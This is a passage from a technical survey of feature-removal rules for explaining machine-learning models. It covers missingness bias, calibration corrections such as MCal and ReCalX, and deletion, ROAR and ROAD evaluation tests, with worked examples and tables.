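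They tested MCal on a vision transformer with three kinds of medical image, on Llama 3.1 with two sets of medical exam questions, and on XGBoost with three medical tables. The next table gives the missingness bias, averaged over masking rates, using the KL measure from the section on constant values. The brain scan figures come from an earlier draft of the paper.

| Method | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer table |
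|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Support for missing inputs | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Retraining on masked inputs | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.00002 |

"Support for missing inputs" means attention masks for the transformer and built-in handling of missing values for XGBoost. XGBoost's built-in handling doubled the bias on the breast cancer table. Retraining was about ten times better than MCal on the brain scans but worse on the other two datasets.

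The comparison with retraining is biased towards MCal, because the retrained model had to handle every masking rate with the same weights, while MCal had a separate calibrator for each rate. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single calibrator for all rates typically does worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tabular datasets, both retraining and the single calibrator sometimes beat MCal. MCal's main advantage is that it works without access to the model's weights, but it needs the logits, which some commercial language models don't provide.

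### Whether the bias is superficial

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs and not a flaw in how the network represents its inputs. But the KL measure, as noted earlier, compares only how often each label occurs, and MCal's loss almost guarantees that these frequencies will match. At the minimum of a cross-entropy loss, where no small change in b brings an improvement, the corrected probability of each class, averaged over the masked inputs used for fitting, equals the fraction of clean inputs with that label. This holds for each masking rate that has its own calibrator, even if the corrected predictions hardly depend on the scan. The KL measure counts labels instead of averaging probabilities, so it need not be exactly zero, but a low value is expected.

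Suppose that half of 100 scans show a tumour and that, once patches are blacked out, the network's tumour score depends only on the brightness of the scan. The network classifies the 20 brightest scans as "tumour", which gives a divergence of 0.19. Adding a suitable constant to the tumour logit makes it classify the 50 brightest scans as "tumour" and reduces the divergence to zero, but the predictions still depend on brightness. Minimising MCal's loss could produce exactly this correction if bright scans are even slightly more likely to show tumours in these data.

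Accuracy is better evidence, because a calibrator can use only the information still in the logits. If two masked scans have the same logits, the calibrator gives them the same corrected output, even if one shows a tumour and the other doesn't. A large gain in accuracy would show that the network had still processed the visible evidence and that only its final scores were wrong. Sridhar and colleagues report that accuracy improved at all masking rates, though elsewhere they describe it as comparable. Part of any gain could come from predicting the most common label when little is visible.

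They also found that explanations computed with MCal did better on a test called sufficiency, which measures how much of the original label's probability remains when only the highest-ranked features are visible. MCal is fitted to give masked inputs their original label, so it should do well on this test whichever features are ranked highest.

Comparing MCal with a network retrained for the same masking rate could show whether the bias is superficial. If the retrained network is much more accurate on masked scans, the frozen network must have lost information before it computed its logits. Radiologists could also outline the tumours to allow two further tests. Hiding only the area outside an outline should leave the prediction mostly unchanged, while hiding the tumour should lower the predicted probability of a tumour. A corrected network that failed either test would have the right class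 frequencies even though its predictions did not depend on the tumour as they should.

An explanation made with MCal describes the frozen network and its calibrators together. This combination is in effect a surrogate that can use only the original network's logits. W can change which class has the highest score, so it may alter the prediction even for a complete input. Leaving complete inputs uncorrected avoids this.

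### Correcting confidence with a temperature

An even smaller correction changes only how confident the network is. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. For example, 70% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.7 should be correct. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) study how hiding features affects calibration, and how that affects explanations.

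They measure the value of a set of features S by how much the cross-entropy loss falls when the network receives S instead of an input with every feature replaced. They prove that

v(S) = baseline bias + I(S) − CE(S)

The baseline bias measures how far the output for a fully masked input is from the true class frequencies, and it is the same for every S. I(S) is the mutual information between the network's output for S and the true label, which is how much the output reveals about the label. CE(S) is the calibration error. Suppose the baseline bias is zero, one set of features has I = 0.30 and CE = 0.10, and another has I = 0.25 and CE = 0.02. The first set is more informative, but because of its larger calibration error its measured value is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, lower than the second set's 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23.

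Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident. ReCalX fits a separate temperature for each range of masking rates by minimising the cross-entropy with the true labels. Decker and colleagues found little benefit in using more than ten ranges. They used 200 labelled examples from each dataset, with ten masked versions of each example per masking level.

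When pixels in ImageNet images were set to zero, ReCalX reduced a vision transformer's largest calibration error across masking rates from 0.262 to 0.008. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only to complete images, raised this error to 0.306. A network that is well calibrated on normal inputs can therefore be badly calibrated on the masked inputs used to explain it.

The evidence that this improves explanations is more limited. On a dataset of electricity prices, retraining a network without the three features that ranked highest raised its loss by 33% if the ranking came from ReCalX and by 24% if it came from the original outputs. Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a single explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared difference from the explanation of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

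2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

For 95% confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference cannot exceed 4, and the bound provides no practical guarantee.

Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which one is largest. ReCalX therefore preserves every predicted label, including the wrong ones. In the example with logits of 2.0 and 1.2, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "healthy" from 0.69 to 0.60, but neither the label nor the KL measure would change.

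ReCalX may also leave the ranking of features unchanged. In leave-one-out, every altered input lacks one feature, so all get the same temperature. With two classes, this temperature changes the size of the scores but not their order. ReCalX can change the order of Shapley values, because they combine outputs from many masking rates and therefore from several temperatures.

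## Testing an explanation by deleting the features it names

Nobody knows how important each pixel or word is to a network, so an attribution can't be checked against known correct values. The usual test is to delete the features it ranks highest and see whether the output falls. But this test also needs a rule for removing features, so it can be distorted by the same errors as the explanation.

### Deletion and insertion curves

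To draw a deletion curve, one removes features from the input in order of importance and records the probability of the original label after each step. An insertion curve starts from an input with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. Sarpong and Commey explain that if the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls faster and the insertion curve rises faster than they would for a random order.

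Suppose a classifier gives the review "Charming, funny little film" a 0.90 probability of being favourable, and an explanation ranks the four words in the order they appear.

| Words deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The area under each curve summarises it in one number. With four equal steps, and half weight for the two end points, the areas are

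deletion = ¼ (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.30

insertion = ¼ (0.05 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.45) = 0.70

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.40 here and would give −0.40 for the reverse ranking. Some studies also delete the least important features first, but *READ* (2026), a paper on video models, points out that this produces the same inputs as insertion, so it provides no new information.

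For text, researchers often use the two scores mentioned in the previous section, which test a chosen set of features E instead of a whole ranking:

sufficiency = v(N) − v(E)

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N \ E)

Here v is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicts for the complete input, so lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. If E contains "charming" and "funny", sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Hase and colleagues average each score over sets containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

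All four scores use v, so they depend on the removal rule. Suppose a cruder substitute makes the classifier's probability drop to 0.10 as soon as any word is missing. Every ranking, including a random one, then has a deletion area of 0.20, which looks better than the 0.30 above.

A test can also favour explanations that use the same removal rule it does, as noted earlier for image baselines. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing should in theory get the best possible deletion and insertion scores, because it measures the effect of zeroing features directly. Strictly, this is guaranteed only for the first deletion, since the effect of later ones depends on how features overlap. A poor score may also be due to the test. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*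 (2025), SHAP scored below a random ranking on insertion, but the test filled in missing features with random draws from a normal distribution, which may have produced strange inputs. Repeating the test with a second removal rule is safer. *READ* does this by filling removed regions with the clip's average in one version and dropping their tokens in the other.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

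Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, object that these tests don't show whether accuracy falls because information was lost or because the altered input is unfamiliar to the network. (Giles Hooker, who studied permutation importance, is a different researcher.) They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs.

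Hase and colleagues give the same reply about test scores as about explanations. They argue that in one fixed network, replacing the pixels caused the whole drop, and that the problem is how readers interpret the score.

Hase and colleagues are right about the cause. However, the drop of 76 points can't be divided into 13 points of lost information and 63 points of distribution shift, because the 13 points come from a different network. The original network may be unable to use the information that the new one extracts from the scattered pixels. Even so, the experiment shows that a large drop alone is no evidence for a ranking, since a random ranking produces one too.

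### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each deletion. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Train a network and calculate attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
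4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Lower accuracy means a better explanation. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. They also tested three methods that combine 15 attributions, each made with random noise added to the image. SmoothGrad averages the attributions, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. They compared these methods with a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

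The first column of figures gives ROAR accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels deleted. The second gives accuracy on the reverse test, which retrains the model on only the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, so higher is better in that column.

| Ranking | Top 90% deleted | Top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
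| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad, gradient | 10.4% | 53.4% |

In the ROAR test, the three basic methods did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues say this held on all three of their datasets and at every level of deletion, although in their figures guided backpropagation was slightly ahead of random at 10% deletion. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better.

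To support the case for retraining, they also built a dataset in which only four of 16 features carried a signal. All 16 contained the same random disturbance in different amounts, and the label was the sign of the signal. They fitted a linear model and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carried no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until they reached the informative features.

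This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear model can use the 12 features to subtract the disturbance. If x₁ is the signal plus the disturbance and x₂ is the disturbance alone, then x₁ − x₂ is exactly the signal. Deleting x₂ leaves the disturbance in the output, even though x₂ by itself contains no information about the label. The original model therefore relied on the 12 features. The retrained model worked without them because it could cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another.

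### When a correct explanation fails

Like LOCO, ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining features, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and predict the label with 90% accuracy, while x₃ predicts it with 60% accuracy. The original network uses x₁ and, slightly, x₃. A correct explanation ranks x₁ first, x₃ second and the unused x₂ last.

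If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new network uses x₂ and accuracy stays at 90%, as if x₁ had not mattered. Accuracy is still 90% after we also delete x₃. An incorrect explanation that ranks x₂ second gets a better score, because deleting x₁ and x₂ lowers accuracy to 60%.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole group of redundant features has been deleted. They expect a sharp drop at some level of deletion to reveal such a group. But in this example, following the correct explanation means deleting x₂ last, so accuracy drops only when no features are left.

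Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case in which an explanation that ignores the model gets a better ROAR score than a faithful one. The data have two random binary features, and the label equals the first. Suppose half of the models to be explained rely on the second feature. A faithful explanation names that feature for those models, and deleting it leaves the label fully predictable. An explanation that always names the first feature scores better, because deleting that feature always removes all information about the label.

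Neighbouring pixels in photographs are largely redundant, so the shape of the deleted area strongly affects accuracy after retraining. Song and colleagues deleted either random single pixels or one random rectangle from each image in CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and retrained. With half of the area deleted, accuracy was 71% for single pixels and 28% for rectangles. With 90% deleted, it was 62% and 5%. Neither kind of mask depends on the network, so a method can improve its ROAR score just by producing compact regions. This may account for some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed seemed to remove whole objects.

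Song and colleagues also blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps improved their ROAR score. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it can make a ranking more accurate by averaging out noise, so these improvements alone don't prove that the test is at fault. The random rectangles are better evidence of a fault, because they contain no information about the network that averaging could reveal.

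### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining can introduce another error. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a grey patch on that side. A retrained network can use the patch's position to answer correctly. Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

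Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give this example and analyse the leak with mutual information. If x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask that records which pixels are gone, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side largely determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If the deleted pixels have a recognisable colour, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask.

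They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network on the masks alone. Masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients gave an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images. The shape of the mask can therefore carry most of the information needed to classify an image, although this doesn't show how much the retrained networks in ROAR relied on it. The leak can be worse when someone trains a selector and a predictor together, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* describes a predictor that reached 72% accuracy from a single irrelevant pixel.

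To make the mask harder to recognise, Rong and colleagues fill each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = ⅙ × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + ¹⁄₁₂ × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

Noisy linear imputation fills in a missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. Each direct neighbour has weight 1/6 and each diagonal one has weight 1/12. If the direct neighbours are 100, 110, 120 and 130 and the diagonal ones are 90, 110, 120 and 140, the average is 76.7 + 38.3 = 115. When two neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation, so all the equations have to be solved together. The noise keeps a network from learning to recognise exact averages.

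They then ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and compared the rankings. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Tests compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
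| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference to the rankings, Rong and colleagues left it out. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds for one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

The agreement makes ROAD more convenient, but two tests with the same fault would also agree. One fault does seem to remain, because compact masks still remove more information than scattered ones. Neighbours can restore scattered pixels almost perfectly, but the middle of a large hole becomes a smooth blur. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* adds that this way of filling pixels doesn't work if very few of the original pixels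 are left.

A control can show how much of an effect comes from deletion in general. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input instead of retraining the model, and compares the result with that of deleting the same number of items at random.

### Negative attributions and keeping features instead

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues ask why ROAR gives poor scores to methods with a sound theoretical basis (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, AAAI 2026). They mainly blame what they call the sign issue. ROAR deletes pixels from the highest attribution downwards, so pixels with large negative attributions stay in the image, and the retrained network can use them to identify the class.

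A feature can be evidence for a class and still have a negative attribution. Suppose that without a patch of grey fur, a classifier's logits are 2 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "car", which gives "dog" a probability of 0.67. The fur adds 0.5 to the logit for "dog" and 1 to the logit for "wolf". The probability of "dog" falls to 0.59, so the fur gets a negative attribution for "dog". If ROAR leaves the fur in the image, the new network can use it to tell dogs from cars.

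One remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. Hooker and colleagues had already squared the attributions, which gives the same ranking, and the three basic methods then did slightly better than random. The sign issue can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random without squaring, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

Cai and colleagues prefer a test they call KEAR (keep and retrain), which keeps the highest-ranked features, deletes the rest and retrains. The earlier correct explanation would pass, because x₁ alone gives 90% accuracy. But an explanation that named the unused duplicate x₂ would pass too, since a new network can learn to use it.

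Their variant KAFT-C makes this less likely because it ties the test much more closely to the original network. It freezes the hidden layers of the network being explained and fine-tunes only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. If the frozen layers ignore x₂, the head gets no useful information when only x₂ is kept, so the incorrect explanation fails the test. Cai and colleagues report that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than KEAR. The speedup comes from using 10% of the training data for 10% of the usual number of passes, not from freezing the layers.

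They pair KAFT-C with a test that deletes features by size of attribution and again fine-tunes only the head. An explanation's final score is the area between the two accuracy curves over all levels of deletion, and better explanations score higher. The table shows results on ImageNet for ResNet-50 and SwinT, a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
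| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over baselines from the data) | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients improve most over their ROAR results. Cai and colleagues also compared them with plain gradients and SmoothGrad on three smaller datasets, where integrated gradients came first. They present this as support for their tests because they expected it on theoretical grounds. But the tests delete features by setting them to the same baseline that integrated gradients use, which favours that method.

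The poor result on SwinT shows that the shared baseline doesn't guarantee success. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be close to zero along most of the path from the baseline, or that the effects of different features may cancel. In their example, f = (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give both features zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. They propose averaging over several paths, but that would not fix this example. Changing x₁ first gives the features scores of 1 and −1, changing x₂ first gives −1 and 1, and both averages are zero.

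An extended version of the paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), recommends reading ROAR and KEAR together. If an explanation is good, accuracy should be higher after keeping the top-ranked features than after removing them. In the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues, with 10% of the pixels left in both cases, the difference is 2.2 points for integrated gradients and 0.9 for gradients, but 43 for VarGrad and 52 for SmoothGrad-Squared. By this measure, the two basic methods now do slightly better than random. The other two keep their large lead, though some of it may come from their compact masks.

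### Birds with parts that can be absent

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests explanations on computer-drawn images, so removed features need no substitutes. A program assembles cartoon-like birds from a body and five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of 50 species has its own combination of parts. To remove a beak, the program draws the same bird without one, which leaves no grey patch or filled hole.

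The training data also includes birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit three species, the label gives those three equal probability. Birds without beaks are therefore within the training distribution, and the correct output for them is known.

The deletion check adds up the attribution within each part, removes every part whose share exceeds a threshold, and counts how often the predicted species changes. The preservation check keeps only those parts and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The single-deletion test removes each part in turn and correlates the drop in the species' logit with the part's attribution.

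Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network, but the order of methods varied between networks. Every method was weak on the single-deletion test, often finding the important parts but failing to rank them reliably. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, tended to miss important parts, although it was among the best methods on ROAR in the 2021 study of predictive information. The bird parts are small, which puts coarse maps at a disadvantage, but the difference also fits the finding that ROAR favours smooth maps.

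The single-deletion results may partly reflect redundancy. Hesse and colleagues drew the 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations, so the other four parts should usually still identify a bird after one is removed. By a rough calculation, this holds for about 86% of birds without a tail and 96% of birds without eyes. An ideal network would classify those birds with the same confidence as before. The size of the drop in the logit may therefore depend partly on chance in training, and failure to predict it would be weak evidence against an explanation method.

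Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their images don't fully represent natural ones, and they recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on real photographs. Because several of their findings agree with earlier studies, they suggest that the findings carry over to real data, but they did not test this directly. Two differences from ordinary networks and data limit how far the results apply. They trained their networks on birds with missing parts, while most networks are trained only on complete images and may respond erratically when something is absent. The species are also random combinations of parts, so FunnyBirds has little of the correlation between features that makes removal difficult in medical records or photographs. Because these conditions are favourable, poor results on FunnyBirds are a reason to distrust a method elsewhere, but a method that does well could still fail on an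 ordinary network.

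## Choosing a removal rule and checking that the result does not depend on it

An investigator can't use deletion tests to choose a removal rule, because the tests already require one. The investigator has to base the choice on their question and on how much access they have to the model.

### Matching the rule to the question

The table sorts the rules by three questions: what the trained network does when someone changes a feature ("Function"), how much the prediction would change if the feature were unknown ("Information"), and how well a new model could do without the feature ("Learning"). "Outputs" means that the investigator has some data and can run the model on any input, but can't see inside the model.

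| Question | Removal rule | Access | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Constant baseline | Outputs | One run per feature set | Features equal to the baseline score zero |
| Function | Marginal fill-in | Outputs | One run per set and draw | Impossible combinations of values |
| Function | Dropping tokens or masking attention | Weights (outputs are enough for deleting text) | One run per set | Outputs for shortened inputs may be arbitrary |
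| Information | Conditional fill-in with a generator | Outputs | Fitting the generator, then one run per set and draw | The generator restores the feature or adds artefacts |
| Information | Surrogate model | Outputs | Training one model, then one run per set | Hides what the network does on unusual inputs |
| Information | Corrected outputs (MCal) | Class scores | Seconds of fitting | Can restore label frequencies without using the evidence |
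| Information | Training on incomplete inputs | Retraining | Training one network | Explains the new network |
| Learning | Refitting without the feature (LOCO) | Retraining | At least one training run per feature | Duplicated features score zero |

If the investigator lacks the access that the right rule needs, a less demanding rule may give similar explanations. Covert and colleagues tested this on census records with 12 features, using a tree-based model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They combined six removal rules with five summaries and used all 30 resulting methods to explain the predictions for 256 people. The rule that required the most computation was to train a separate model for each of the 4,096 subsets of features. The surrogate gave the closest explanations to this rule on average, although it occasionally made large errors. Marginal fill-in was further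 away in most cases. Replacing features with their average or most common value, or with values drawn uniformly from their range, tended to give very different explanations.

This ranking applies to the information question. For an investigator who asks about the function, agreement with separately trained models is no advantage.

### Repeating the measurement with another rule

The first check is to repeat the measurement with another removal rule suited to the same question. Marginal and conditional fill-in are a poor pair because their results should differ when features are correlated.

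A comparison of removal rules should keep everything else the same. Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating disagreements between explanations. The investigator first confirms that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and finally estimates each method's sampling error by running it with a larger budget. If only the removal rule differs, any disagreement beyond the sampling error comes from the rule.

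Two nearly identical rules will agree even if both are wrong. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines for integrated gradients on EVA-02, a vision transformer. With five single-colour baselines, the area under the deletion curve stayed between 0.537 and 0.538, but it rose to 0.659 with a baseline made by permuting windows of the image. These scores are averages over many images, so they could match even if the attribution maps for individual images differed.

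In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features. They used KernelSHAP to explain a support vector machine, and integrated gradients and two related methods to explain a network with one hidden layer. They then replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and recorded how much the F1 score fell. F1 is a measure of accuracy that remains informative when one class is rare.

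No baseline was best everywhere. Four usually did well: a constant, a blurred copy of the record, a copy with normally distributed noise, and values from the training data. Uniform noise and the most distant observation often did little or no better than a random control. Uniform noise had done well on images in the tests by Sturmfels and colleagues, so a baseline that does well on one kind of data can do poorly on another. The good result for constants may not hold for raw data, because Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features. If their constant was zero, it was also the average of each of those features.

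The size of the difference between two rules' results is more useful than a test of whether they differ, because with enough data even a trivial difference is statistically significant. On house-price data, *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) found that Shapley values from other removal rules differed significantly from those for marginal fill-in (p < 0.01). The investigator also needs to know whether the conclusion changes. Covert and colleagues applied 25 methods to a model that classifies breast cancers from the activity of 100 genes in 510 patients. The scores varied, but most methods ranked the same gene, ESR1, first.

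When two removal rules lead to different conclusions, a deletion test usually can't settle which is right. Covert and colleagues showed this with a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. They explained its loss on 100 digits, then measured the average loss as they deleted pixels from most to least important. A higher loss suggests a better ranking. The table compares two sets of Shapley values, one computed by setting pixels to zero and the other with a surrogate.

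| How the test removed pixels | Explanation using zeros | Explanation using a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| New model trained on incomplete digits | 0.69 | 3.73 |

Each explanation scored best on the test that used its own removal rule. Covert and colleagues point out that the new model approximates conditional fill-in, as the surrogate does, so it is not a neutral way to compare the explanations. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise argues that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on the baseline.

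### Covering an area that should not matter

The next check applies the same removal to a part of the input that should be irrelevant. In an invented example, a network gives a brain scan a 0.92 probability of showing a tumour. Blackening the tumour lowers this to 0.41, a drop of 0.51. Blackening a healthy area of the same size and shape instead, with the tumour still visible, lowers it to 0.47, a drop of 0.45. The second drop is 88% as large as the first, so the first is not strong evidence that the network relies on the tumour.

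The four possible combinations of tumour and patch show why it is wrong to credit the tumour with the 0.06 difference between the two drops.

| | No black patch | Black patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour visible | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Tumour not visible | Unknown | 0.41 |

The tumour's effect on the original scan is 0.92 minus the unknown value. The difference between the drops, 0.47 − 0.41 = 0.06, is the tumour's effect in a scan that also has a black patch, assuming that the patch has the same effect in both places and that the healthy area contains no useful information. The two effects are equal only if the patch lowers the probability by the same amount whether or not the tumour is visible.

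In this example, the two drops can't simply add up, because blackening both areas would then lower the probability by 0.96, to −0.04. Using logits, ln(p/(1 − p)), rules out impossible values but still assumes that the effects add. On that scale, the two drops differ by 0.24, so removing the tumour without leaving a patch would lower the probability only from 0.92 to 0.90. The three measurements also fit the assumption that the patch has no effect once the tumour is gone. In that case, removing the tumour without leaving a patch would lower the probability by 0.51, to 0.41.

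A fill that leaves no patch can supply the unknown value. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses the average of each pixel over all healthy training samples. Suppose this fill lowers the probability to 0.12 when it covers the tumour, but only to 0.91 when it covers the healthy area. The drop of 0.80 is credible because the control drop is only 0.01. If 0.12 is about right for the unknown value, the black patch was moving the probability towards the middle, from 0.92 to 0.47 with the tumour visible and from 0.12 to 0.41 without it, so the subtraction would have missed nearly all of the tumour's effect.

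The average fill can also fail, so it needs its own control. The paper that uses it reports that its deletion test results varied with the fill and that there was no clear criterion for choosing one.

One control area is rarely enough. With 19 control areas of the same size and shape as the tumour, the tumour would produce the largest of the 20 drops by chance only one time in 20, provided position alone makes no difference. Randomly chosen areas show how much the network reacts to a patch of that size, but some may contain relevant tissue, so it is worth also asking a radiologist to mark irrelevant areas before anyone sees the network's outputs. The control areas must not already be black, as some patches are in the brain scans of Sridhar and colleagues. Blacking out such an area would cause no drop, however badly the network reacts to black elsewhere.

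For a whole attribution map, a random ranking can serve as the control. As described earlier, deleting the patches that LIME ranked highest changed a ResNet-50's predictions no faster than deleting random ones. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that once researchers retrained the network with half of the patches missing, its own explanation did best. The random control therefore revealed a fault in how the original network handled black patches.

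### Counting labels on masked inputs

A single scan can't show whether black patches generally shift the network towards one label. To check this, the investigator can apply the control masks to many scans and count the labels, as described earlier. Suppose the network labels 50 of 100 scans "tumour", but only 22 after the investigator blackens a healthy area in each. Part of any drop in the tumour score may then come from the patch itself.

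The masks should hide as much of the image as the explanation does, and the investigator should also count changes in individual predictions.

### Repeating over training seeds

If retraining is possible, the investigator can train several copies of the network from different seeds and explain the same input with each. If the predictions agree but the attributions vary widely, as in the earlier example of ten classifiers, each set of attributions describes only its own copy and shouldn't be used to support claims about the data or about networks of that type.

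Variation between seeds also limits how finely one can compare explanation methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) ran the remove-and-retrain test on census data with four seeds. Its five methods scored between 0.3940 and 0.4005, with standard deviations of up to 0.004. The paper describes the rankings as stable but also reports that the confidence intervals of neighbouring methods overlap, so their order remains uncertain.

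Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much attributions can differ between two models. For leave-one-out scores and Shapley values with d features,

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d × D

The left-hand side is the distance between the two lists of attributions, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences. D is the largest difference between the outputs of the models f and f′. This maximum is taken over every possible input for constant baselines and marginal fill-in, but only over inputs that can occur in the data for conditional fill-in.

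They illustrated this with two logistic regressions on four features, one with weights of 5, 0, 3 and 1 and the other with weights of 0, 5, 3 and 1. When the first two features were always equal, the models made identical predictions and had almost the same conditional Shapley values, while their baseline and marginal values could differ widely. The advantage of conditional fill-in shrank as the correlation between those two features fell. If baseline attributions vary between models trained with different seeds and conditional ones don't, the models probably differ mainly in their behaviour away from the data. This inference requires a good generator, because the proof assumes the conditional distribution is known exactly.

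Conditional fill-in has the weaker guarantee when the model stays fixed and the input changes slightly:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × g × ‖x − x′‖

For constant baselines and marginal fill-in, g = L, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. For conditional fill-in, g = L + 2BM, where B is the largest size of the output (1 for a probability) and M is how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts when the available ones change. If the features are independent, M is zero.

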